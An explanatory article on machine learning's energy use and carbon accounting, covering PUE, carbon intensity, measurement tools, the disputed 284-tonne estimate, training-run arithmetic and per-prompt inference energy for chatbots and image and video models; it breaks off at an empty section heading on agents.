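# The environmental cost of machine learning: energy use, carbon accounting and what is left for future generations

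## From a computation to a tonne of carbon dioxide

In machine learning, a computer works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This method produces the systems that people now call AI, such as chatbots, translators and image generators. These systems run on computers that use electricity, much of it from power stations that burn coal or gas. Many of the buildings that house the computers use water for cooling. Making the hardware also requires mining and refining raw materials, and its owners discard it after some years.

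The electricity powers two kinds of computation, training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's internal numbers, called parameters, before anyone uses the model. Inference is the computation a trained model does to answer a request. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A single inference takes far less computation, but inferences continue for as long as the model is in service.

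Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that machine learning needs. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which began as a chip for drawing images. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A server for training often holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. Servers stand in racks in a data centre, which also has to power storage systems, networking equipment, cooling, emergency power supplies and lights for the staff, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI*.

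### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts (W). The energy it uses over a period is its power multiplied by the number of hours, measured in watt-hours (Wh). According to Nowtricity, a website that tracks emissions from electricity, an hour's work on a laptop uses 30 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. An efficient washing machine uses 0.7 kWh for a full load, and an electric car uses about 4.5 kWh to travel 30 kilometres.

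A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh). According to LowCarbonPower's *Electricity in Poland in 2025/2026*, Poland used about 4.4 MWh of electricity per inhabitant in the year to October 2026, including industrial use. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand MWh, enough for about 230 people for a year at that rate. Countries' electricity use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a thousand GWh. Norway used 138.6 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh that year for all kinds of computing, including AI. The IEA projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, which it compares to slightly more than Japan's total electricity use today.

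Power and energy are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because a machine that draws more power can finish a job with less energy. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They trained the same image classifier twice, with the same pictures and the same number of passes over them. They changed only the batch size, which is the number of pictures the model processes before each update to its parameters. With batches of 512, the server drew a median of 4.68 kW and used 123 kWh over almost 27 hours. With batches of 4,096, it drew 6.26 kW but used only 30 kWh, because it finished in just over five hours.

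### The two equations

Nearly every carbon figure for a piece of computing comes from two multiplications:

energy (kWh) = equipment power (kW) × time (hours) × PUE

emissions (g CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would go to computing. At 1.5, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another half a kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. An industry group, The Green Grid, introduced the ratio in 2007. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average among operators who responded fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as they made the cheap improvements, and then more slowly to 1.52 in 2026. That average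 gives a small old site the same weight as a huge new one. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) weights sites by size and reports an average of 1.36. New facilities routinely reach 1.3 or lower.

PUE measures only part of a data centre's efficiency. Donnellan and colleagues point out that it leaves out trade-offs between electricity and water, because an operator can often cool with less of one by using more of the other. It also counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment, so an operator who replaces them with a more efficient liquid system outside the server can cut the electricity bill and still report a worse PUE.

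The other factor, carbon intensity, is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). This unit counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. Carbon intensity depends mainly on what power stations burn. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), which counts only carbon dioxide, gives a world average of 435 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025, with India at 695, China at 530 and the European Union at 170.

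### One server for one day

The Brookhaven server makes a convenient example. While it trained a language model of 13 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures, it drew a median of 7.92 kW. Suppose it does that for a full day in a building with the average PUE of 1.52:

7.92 kW × 24 hours × 1.52 = 289 kWh

That is about what 24 people in Poland use in a day, at the national rate given above.

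Coal supplied 52.8% of Poland's electricity in 2025, and according to Clean Energy Wire's *Poland stumbles through energy transition with uneven progress and political headwind*, the country's electricity has the highest carbon intensity in the EU. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives an average of 676.6 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour consumed there, so the server's day of work would emit about 195 kilograms. In Norway, where hydropower supplied 89% of generation and Electricity Maps gives an average of 30.1 grams, the same computation would emit 8.7 kilograms.

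Running continuously, the Polish server reaches a tonne of CO2e in just over five days, and the Norwegian one in about 115. On its eleventh day, the Polish server passes two tonnes, the annual limit per person that Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) cite in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* for keeping warming under 1.5°C.

The arithmetic is easy, and the trouble lies in the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with one of them changed at a time.

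| Input changed | Energy (kWh) | Poland (kg CO2e) | Norway (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | 195 | 8.7 |
| PUE of 1.3, a modern building | 247 | 167 | 7.4 |
| Manufacturer's rated power, 10.2 kW | 372 | 252 | 11.2 |
| Server switched on but idle, 1.86 kW | 68 | 46 | 2.0 |
| Polish carbon intensity from LowCarbonPower, 519 g | 289 | 150 | – |

Outsiders routinely use a server's rated power because the companies that run the servers seldom publish meter readings. Rated power is the most the maker expects the machine to draw, and even a stress test at Brookhaven reached only 8.48 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports an error of 27 to 37% for estimates based on rated power for this type of server. A figure for one server also soon goes out of date. NVIDIA lists 14.5 kW for the newer DGX B300, which also has eight accelerators.

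The gap between the two Polish carbon intensities is more troubling, because both publishers specialise in the subject. The figures cover different twelve-month periods, but coal supplied a little over half of the electricity in both, so a cleaner grid can hardly explain a gap of that size. The publishers probably differ in method, for instance in the emissions they assign to a kilowatt-hour from coal. The choice of source changes the footprint here by 45 kilograms a day, so a footprint quoted without the source of its carbon intensity is incomplete. Location still has the largest effect in the table, since moving from Poland to Norway divides the result by 22.

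### What goes into the count, and on whose account

The example covers the electricity used by one server and its share of the building's electricity. It leaves out the separate machines that store the training data, the failed attempts before the successful run, and the factory that made the chips. The system boundary separates what an assessor counts from what they leave out. Two careful assessors who draw it in different places will publish different footprints for the same model, even though neither has made an error.

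Assessors often separate operational from embodied emissions. Operational emissions come from running the equipment, and the two equations cover only these. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and the buildings. They don't shrink when a server moves to a cleaner grid, so they make up a much larger share of the total for a server in Norway than for an identical one in Poland.

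Companies sort their emissions into three scopes defined by the GHG Protocol, a body that writes greenhouse-gas accounting rules for business. Scope 1 is a company's direct emissions from things it owns or controls, such as the diesel that a data centre burns in its backup generators. Scope 2 is the emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers, which for the owner of a data centre includes those from making the accelerators. An emission's scope depends on which company is reporting it, so the same gram can appear in several companies' accounts. Carbon dioxide from a power station is scope 1 for the utility, scope 2 for the data centre that buys the electricity, and scope 3 for a firm that rents servers there.

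The current Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but gives them discretion over scope 3, where most embodied emissions fall. For scope 2, a company may calculate its emissions from the local grid average (location-based accounting) or from the generation it has contracted for (market-based accounting), and the two results can differ widely. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) sets out how the body will merge its corporate, scope 2 and scope 3 documents into a single standard.

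### How the subject began

By 2016 a few researchers had measured the electricity that image-recognition models use, but they had not converted it into carbon. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated both electricity and carbon for models that process language. They ran several models for up to a day each on one to three GPUs and sampled power readings from the chips. They took the length of a full training run and the number of chips from what the models' developers had published. Then they applied the two equations, with a PUE of 1.58 and the American average of 0.954 pounds (433 grams) of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. They call the first result "total power", although it is an amount of energy, in kilowatt-hours.

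"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated that training BERT, a language model from Google, used 1,507 kWh and emitted 652 kilograms of CO2e, which it compared to a flight across America. Its estimate for a single training run of a large translation model was 87 kilograms. For an automated search through thousands of variants of that model's design, the estimate was 284 tonnes, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel. Researchers at Google later disputed the 284-tonne figure.

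Another comparison in the paper is more reliable, because Strubell and her co-authors had the logs of their own project. Over 172 days they launched 4,789 training jobs to develop one language-analysis system. Training the finished system once emitted an estimated 18 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Including all the tuning and experiments for the same system raised the estimate to 36 tonnes, about 2,000 times as much.

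A month later, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) set out a programme for the research community in *Green AI*. The computation used for the largest models had grown an estimated 300,000-fold in six years. They used "Red AI" to mean research that improves accuracy through massive computing power, and "Green AI" to mean research that gets new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers from each conference claimed accuracy as their main contribution. They argued that the computation needed to produce a result is proportional to the product of three quantities: the computation needed to process one example, the size of the dataset, and the number of experiments. Most work on efficiency at the time reduced only the first.

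They proposed judging papers on efficiency as well as accuracy. They chose to measure efficiency by the number of arithmetic operations rather than by carbon emissions, which vary with the place and time of the run. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, because a method shouldn't get credit for running on low-carbon electricity. Operation counts are less useful as a guide to environmental impact. The two image-classifier runs at Brookhaven involved essentially the same operations, but one used four times as much electricity as the other.

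Researchers still use this vocabulary. A review with the same title, *Green AI* (2025), found that they base their definitions on the one by Schwartz and colleagues. The wording it quotes is softer than the original, since it expects researchers only to consider how much computation they use and try to reduce it. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also organises the debate around red and green AI.

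Both founding papers raised fairness as well as climate, because researchers without a large budget could no longer repeat the leading results. They also outlined three questions that people still argue over. The first is how much electricity, water and material machine learning uses, which is harder to measure because companies keep their meter readings private. The second is who should account for that use, since the same kilowatt-hour could reasonably be attributed to a utility, a data centre, a model's developer or its users. The third is what standard to use in judging whether the amount is too much. One standard is two tonnes per person. Others start from what people now owe to future generations, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether leaving other kinds of wealth can meet that obligation.

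## Measuring the electricity a model uses

To measure the energy a computation uses, an engineer reads the power at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of its interval, and adds up the results. A meter at the wall socket gives a higher total than a sensor on the accelerator for the same job, because it also measures the electricity used by the memory and fans and lost in the power supply.

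Many published figures are not measured in this way but estimated from a proxy, a quantity that is easier to find and tends to rise with energy use. The usual proxies are the number of arithmetic operations, the number of parameters, accelerator-hours (chips multiplied by hours) and the chips' rated power.

### Why fewer operations can take more energy

Researchers usually count floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. This arithmetic takes much less energy than fetching the numbers from memory. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, give figures of 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a watt-second) for a read from main memory and 0.21 for a 16-bit operation, a ratio of about 6,000. A model that keeps reusing numbers already on the chip can therefore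 do more arithmetic than another and still finish sooner. They cite an automated search that found models that ran faster despite needing 2.4 times as many operations. At Google, where most of the authors worked, machine learning accounted for 70–80% of floating-point operations but only 10–15% of energy use in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021.

Chips also draw a lot of power while they wait for data. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) recorded model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful arithmetic, in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. With batches of 128 examples, the chips averaged 28–44% of their peak. With batches of one, they fell below 1.3% but still drew about 60% as much power as with the larger batches, so each useful operation used more than ten times as much energy. The same effect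 probably explains much of the fourfold gap between the two image-classifier runs at Brookhaven. The "GPU utilisation" figure in monitoring software is a poor guide to this inefficiency because it records the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all, and on one AMD chip it was 100% at every batch size.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its energy use when the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Google's GLaM, a language model from 2021, has seven times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, but activates only about 8% of them for each piece of text. According to Patterson and colleagues, GPT-3 took 2.8 times as much energy to train as GLaM, though it was also trained on older chips.

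Accelerator-hours are a better guide when the chips are the same. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) gives figures for training the same small language model on two NVIDIA chips. The older T4 took 22% longer than the L4 to process the same amount of text but used 74% more energy.

### Meters, sensors, trackers and estimates

A meter between the wall socket and the machine is the most direct instrument. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used a basic plug-in meter, of a type that can cost less than €10, with a camera to photograph its display and software to read the digits. Such a meter covers everything inside the machine but not the building's cooling and power conversion, which is why the energy equation includes PUE. It also can't separate one job's energy from another's. In the experiments for *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, a meter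 for a whole shared server overstated one job's energy about 11-fold.

In a data centre, engineers can read power from a controller on the server's main board, from the unit that distributes electricity to a rack, or from the building's main meter. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) notes that measuring at these outer points gives a more accurate total but makes it hard to tell which component used the electricity.

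Most recent NVIDIA accelerators have a built-in sensor that measures the current through a small resistor, and anyone logged in to the machine can read the result with a standard command, nvidia-smi. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared the readings from more than 70 GPUs with an external power meter. They found an error of 5%, which is 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. NVIDIA's documentation gave the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts.

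They also found a more serious problem with two data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. The power readings on these chips cover only 25% of the running time, so they miss even large changes in power during the other 75%. One short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Better measurement practice cut the error in energy by an average of 35%. Errors from the gaps should largely average out over a long, steady training run, but they can badly distort the measurement of a brief task. For brief tasks, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) recommends using the chip's running total of energy instead of its power readings, which are averages over a full second.

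Even a perfect chip sensor would miss the energy used by the rest of the server. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between the energy counter built into Intel processors and the power the machine draws from the mains, but the counter could still fall short by a constant amount. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) lists what remains after the readings for accelerators, processors and memory: fans, losses in voltage conversion, the power supply, the main board and the drives.

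No fixed multiplier converts GPU readings into the energy a whole system uses. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) describes an attempt to predict that energy from GPU readings by regression, with an average error of 28% to 44% depending on the language model. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, the server's meter read 3.9 times as much as the chip sensor even when the job had the server to itself.

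Trackers such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker are free software libraries that a researcher adds to a training script. By default, CodeCarbon reads the sensors every 15 seconds and Carbontracker every 10. Each then adds up the energy and multiplies the total by a carbon intensity to estimate emissions. Errors in the sensor readings affect the results, and trackers need a rule for components they can't read. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues looked up these rules in seven tools. CodeCarbon assigns 0.375 watts to each gigabyte of memory in use. If it can't read the processor's counter, it assumes that the processor runs at half its rated power, which it takes to be 85 watts if it doesn't recognise the processor. Carbontracker leaves the processor out if it can't read the counter. On Grid5000, a French research cluster with power meters, CodeCarbon reported 80–96% of the metered energy and Carbontracker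 64–66%.

Fischer ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation and found that CodeCarbon underestimated their electricity use by 20–30% throughout. Correcting its results on that machine would mean multiplying them by 1.25 to 1.43. He concludes that published results from CodeCarbon are underestimates. However, he tested only inference on one machine, and the results from Grid5000 suggest that the shortfall varies between machines.

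Someone without access to the machine has to estimate its electricity use from public facts. Users of online calculators such as ML CO2 Impact enter the type of chip and the hours it ran, and the calculator multiplies the hours by the chip's rated power. Fischer found that these estimates were up to 40% too high or too low. They were too high for small models, which don't keep the chip busy, and too low for large ones, because the calculator's 300 watts covered only the GPU, while the whole workstation drew 534 watts with the most demanding language model. For models of intermediate size, the two errors roughly cancelled out.

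Estimates can be more accurate if they account for utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner predicted the power of a GPU from its model FLOPs utilisation with an average error of about 10%. Fitting each batch size and number format separately reduced the error to about 1%. The method requires a calibration run on the same type of chip. It predicts only the chip's sensor reading, so the power used by the rest of the server must be measured or estimated separately.

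### MLPerf Power

Two manufacturers can't usefully compare their energy measurements if they meter different parts of a machine for different lengths of time. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for measuring energy in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests for machine-learning hardware. A consortium of more than 20 organisations wrote the rules.

Entrants run the same set of models and meter the whole system. In the inference tests for larger machines, a second computer synchronises its clock with the tested machine, starts the work and records the readings from an approved power analyser. The measurement must last at least 60 seconds, so shorter tasks repeat in a loop. For most of these tests, the score is the number of samples, such as images, that the system processes per joule (one watt for one second).

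Training systems can have thousands of servers, which makes separate analysers impractical. Entrants instead use the power readings their cluster already collects for each server. They may estimate the power of the network switches if they document how. The energy to train a model is the sum of these readings between the logged start and end of the run. A committee reviews each entry, and MLPerf publishes the accepted ones with their documentation.

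MLPerf's measurement rules leave out data preparation, separate storage servers and any cooling outside the servers. The fans in an air-cooled server count, but the pumps and chillers that serve a liquid-cooled one don't, so the comparison favours liquid cooling. The rules also don't adjust for the data centre's overhead (PUE), because the test is meant to rate machines. An MLPerf figure is therefore lower than the electricity a data centre would buy for the same job.

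By 2024 the collection held 1,841 results from 60 systems, but only 12 were for training. In those 12, using 64 times as many accelerators to train models such as Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, cut the training time by 93% but raised energy use 3.8-fold. A developer in a hurry can therefore use several times as much electricity to reach the same result, and a count of the model's operations would not show the increase.

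### The 284-tonne estimate

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that an automated search through model designs, known as a neural architecture search, had emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e. This is the best-known estimate made from public information. Researchers at Google had used the search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and named the result the Evolved Transformer. Their paper did not report energy use or emissions, so Strubell and her colleagues based their estimate on its description of the search. Patterson and colleagues later used Google's internal data and calculated 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

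The largest error was in the amount of computation. The search had tested variants on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the designs it selected. Strubell and her co-authors assumed that it had trained every variant on the full-size task, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from the hardware and the site. The 2019 calculation assumed the P100, a GPU designed mainly for graphics, in a data centre with average PUE and average electricity. Google had used its TPUs in one of its own, more efficient data centres.

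Patterson and colleagues also report that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours. Emissions of 3.2 tonnes from that much electricity imply about 427 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as the 433 grams in the 2019 calculation, so nearly all of the error was in the energy estimate. At 433 grams, the 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes corresponds to about 656 megawatt-hours.

Some later authors made a further mistake by treating the emissions from the search, which Google ran once, as the emissions from training an Evolved Transformer, which recur each time someone trains the model. According to Patterson and colleagues, training the medium-sized version takes 120 TPU-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, so the mistake overstated emissions by a factor of about 120,000. The comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars spread as a description of this training run, which emits less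 than an average American car trip.

The correction came from Google, whose emissions were in question, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind it. Its main point is still convincing because Google's published paper had already described the stand-in task, although Patterson and colleagues admit that it did so "subtly". Strubell herself made suggestions for an earlier version of their work. A closer reading of the paper, or a letter to the researchers, could have prevented the error of a factor of 18.7. The factor of five was harder to avoid, since only Google knew how much power its chips drew and how efficient the data center was. Patterson and colleagues call the original error understandable for that reason, and they ask developers to publish energy use and emissions with their results.

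### What a large training run uses

Patterson and colleagues were able to estimate the electricity used to train GPT-3 because OpenAI and Microsoft shared information about the training. They estimated that it used roughly 1.3 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.012% of Microsoft's electricity use in 2020, and that it would have taken a single V100 accelerator 405 years. Training GLaM took just under half a gigawatt-hour.

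Outsiders seldom get such data. Developers usually keep even the number of operations secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many used "considerably less". The 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

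Turning operations into electricity takes three more numbers. Suppose that each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that it draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the network, and that the building has a PUE of 1.1, which Patterson and colleagues give as typical of large cloud companies:

10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds = 69.4 million chip-hours

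69.4 million hours × 1.4 kW × 1.1 = 107 GWh

With 100,000 chips, the run would last 29 days. It would use about 80 times as much electricity as GPT-3's training, or what 24,000 people in Poland use in a year. At the world average of 435 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 47,000 tonnes. These figures cover only the final run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it.

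The chip's speed and power are reasonable assumptions. The speed is 40% of the peak of a chip rated at 10^15 operations per second, which falls within the range that Enskat and Wiesner measured. The power is between the 0.99 kilowatts per accelerator of the Brookhaven server and the 1.81 that NVIDIA lists for the DGX B300. The table shows the effect of changing them.

| Assumption changed | Energy (GWh) |
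|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| Useful work at 44% of peak | 97 |
| Useful work at 28% of peak | 153 |
| 0.99 kW per chip | 76 |
| 1.81 kW per chip | 138 |
| PUE of 1.52, the survey average | 148 |
| 44% of peak and 0.99 kW | 69 |
| 28% of peak, 1.81 kW and PUE of 1.52 | 273 |
| Half as many operations | 53 |
| Three times as many operations | 321 |

For a fixed number of operations, the highest estimate of electricity use is four times the lowest. The true range is probably narrower, because the assumptions depend on one another. A chip that does less useful work also draws less power, and the newer accelerators that draw 1.81 kilowatts complete more operations per second.

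The number of operations is harder to determine from outside. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the Claude Opus 4 models had each taken 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100 accelerators' worth of computing. After Anthropic's statement, he halved the hardware estimate to about 25,000 accelerators. His guess had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which a chip usually performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Mistaking one for the other can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of about two, even with the right count. Nesov added that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the limit. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, the estimate would be 321 gigawatt-hours, as in the table's last row.

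## How much energy one answer takes

An assessor can report the energy of a training run as a single total, but has to divide the energy of inference by some amount of service. In life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's impacts from raw material to disposal, that amount is called the functional unit. For paint, it might be a square metre of wall covered for ten years. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a quantitative reference for the value a process provides, used to compare systems that provide the same thing.

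Chatbot energy use is usually measured per prompt, meaning one request from a user. This is a poor unit because one prompt can ask for much more than another. A question about the capital of Peru is one prompt, and so is a request to find and fix a fault in a large program.

### Why prompts differ so much

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time. The chip must fetch the model's active parameters from memory again for each token written, so most of the energy goes into writing. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reports readings from an A100 chip's energy counter while a model worked on software tasks. The energy used was 967 millijoules (thousandths of a watt-second) for each token written, 30.5 for each new token read, and 1.36 for each token that the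 server had already processed and stored.

The energy per token also depends on how many people are using the model. A server can answer many requests in one batch, so that one fetch of the parameters serves all of them. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy use of 46 models across seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 accelerators. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. They also made each user wait longer for the next token, so a company that promises fast answers uses more electricity per token.

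Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the same measurements, an ordinary chat answer averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules of GPU energy, or 0.05 Wh. An answer to a difficult problem, with reasoning switched on, averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules, or 1.28 Wh. The reasoned answers were ten times as long but used 25 times as much energy, because the server keeps interim results in memory for every token of every unfinished answer, so fewer long answers fit in a batch. With one model, Qwen 3 32B, a B200 could work on 512 chat answers at a time but only 128 reasoned ones, and the energy per token doubled.

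Energy use also depends on the model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, all active at once, used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a 30-billion-parameter version that activates only three billion at a time. Attaching an image to the prompt multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and attaching a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. Some systems also use tools. They search the web or run a program, feed the result back to the model, and repeat, so one request from a user becomes dozens of requests to the model.

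### Google's measurement of Gemini

Outsiders can't see how long a commercial chatbot's answers are or how full its batches run, but in August 2025 Google published measurements from its own data centres in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran them. They measured power at each machine's power supply, included the energy used while machines stood idle in reserve, and multiplied by the site's PUE. Then they divided the energy used over a day or longer by the number of prompts in that period.

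The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about as much as a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead used the remaining 0.02 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure much as most published benchmarks do, and got 0.10 Wh. Counting only the accelerators lowers the figure from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. Counting only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a benchmark on a fully occupied machine, lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

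Even the wider boundary covers only text prompts to the Gemini app, and it leaves out the energy used by the internet connection, the user's device and model training. An assessor can spread the training energy over all the prompts the model will answer.

Google's published median energy per prompt is the mean for a single model. Its researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the day's middle prompt in that ranking. Suppose that 95% of prompts go to a model that averages 0.24 Wh and 5% to a model that averages 24 Wh. The reported median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean over all prompts is 1.43 Wh. The heavy model accounts for 84% of the electricity, and its consumption could double without changing the median.

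Those proportions are invented, and Google has not published the real ones. Elsworth and colleagues report that the distribution can be skewed, with a small share of prompts using a disproportionate amount of energy because they involve many tokens or go to models with few users. They chose the median because a few extreme prompts would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. The median is a fair choice for estimating how much energy an ordinary question uses, but calculating Gemini's total electricity use requires the mean, which gives the total when multiplied by the number of prompts.

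### Altman's figure for ChatGPT

Two months before Google's study, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the future of AI, that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. The essay does not explain how the figure was obtained.

Altman's 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query and Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt do not show that Gemini is more efficient, though news reports often compare them as if they did. An "average" is normally a mean, which lies above the median when a few prompts use much more energy than the rest, so ChatGPT's typical prompt might use less than Gemini's. But Altman did not say what equipment or overhead his figure covers. If it covers only the accelerators, applying Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy (1.72) would raise it to about 0.58 Wh. He also did not say whether a "query" includes requests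 for images or long reasoning. Fernandez and colleagues cite these two disclosures as an example of figures that are hard to compare because outsiders don't know what work the systems were doing.

Independent estimates are similar. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that an H100 needs about one second to process a ChatGPT query. It assumed that each chip, with its share of other equipment, draws 70% of a maximum of 1,500 watts, which gives 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, gives a median of 0.31 Wh for very large models run efficiently at large scale, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

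The agreement makes about 0.3 Wh credible for a plain text answer in 2025, though four separate measurements would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's result depends on a rough guess that the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, and a guess of 20% would have halved the energy estimate.

### Benchmarks on open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and measure its energy use directly. The AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, does this under fixed conditions so that buyers can compare models. Its testers run each model on H100 GPUs, one prompt at a time, and record the GPUs' energy use with CodeCarbon software.

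In December 2025 the project released a study of 40 models with and without reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models used 30 times more "power" (it must mean energy) on average to answer 1,000 prompts. Individual models vary widely. According to the AI Energy Score leaderboard, SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, used 18 Wh for 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 12,791 Wh with it on, about 700 times as much. The ratio is probably so large because the model's answers were very short without reasoning as well as very long with it. With reasoning on, it used 12.8 Wh per answer, more than the 8.5 Wh that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 40 times as many parameters, used at its highest reasoning setting. The smaller gpt-oss-20b used 1.1 Wh per answer at its low reasoning setting, 4.1 Wh at medium and 5.5 Wh at high.

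The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan group that wrote *Where Do the Joules Go?*, simulates a busy commercial service instead. Its testers send the server requests continuously until the batch size is stable, then divide the energy the GPU uses by the number of tokens it produces.

The two designs can give very different results. Elsworth and colleagues found published measurements for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that ranged from about 0.28 Wh to 1.7 Wh per prompt. The higher figure matches the AI Energy Score's entry for the closely related Llama 3 70B. Processing prompts one at a time makes the test easy to repeat and resembles one person using a private server, but the batched measurement is a better guide for a chatbot with millions of users. Both benchmarks mainly measure the GPU, so comparing them with Google's 0.24 Wh also requires adding the energy used by everything else.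 The AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for processors and memory and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56.

### Images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Every step runs the whole model, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the model's size does. Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 50 steps, used more energy per picture than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion parameters and 28 steps. The 12 image generators on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, all tested in February 2025, used between 0.19 and 1.64 Wh per image.

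A video multiplies this by its number of frames. In the Michigan measurements, generating one video took between 26 kilojoules (7 Wh) and 1.16 megajoules (322 Wh). The highest figure is for HunyuanVideo, which produced 129 frames, or about five seconds of film at 24 frames a second. Its GPUs alone used nearly half as much electricity as an efficient washing machine uses for a full load. The videos took roughly 140 to 6,300 times as much energy as the average chat answer in the same study.

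### Agents and coding sessions

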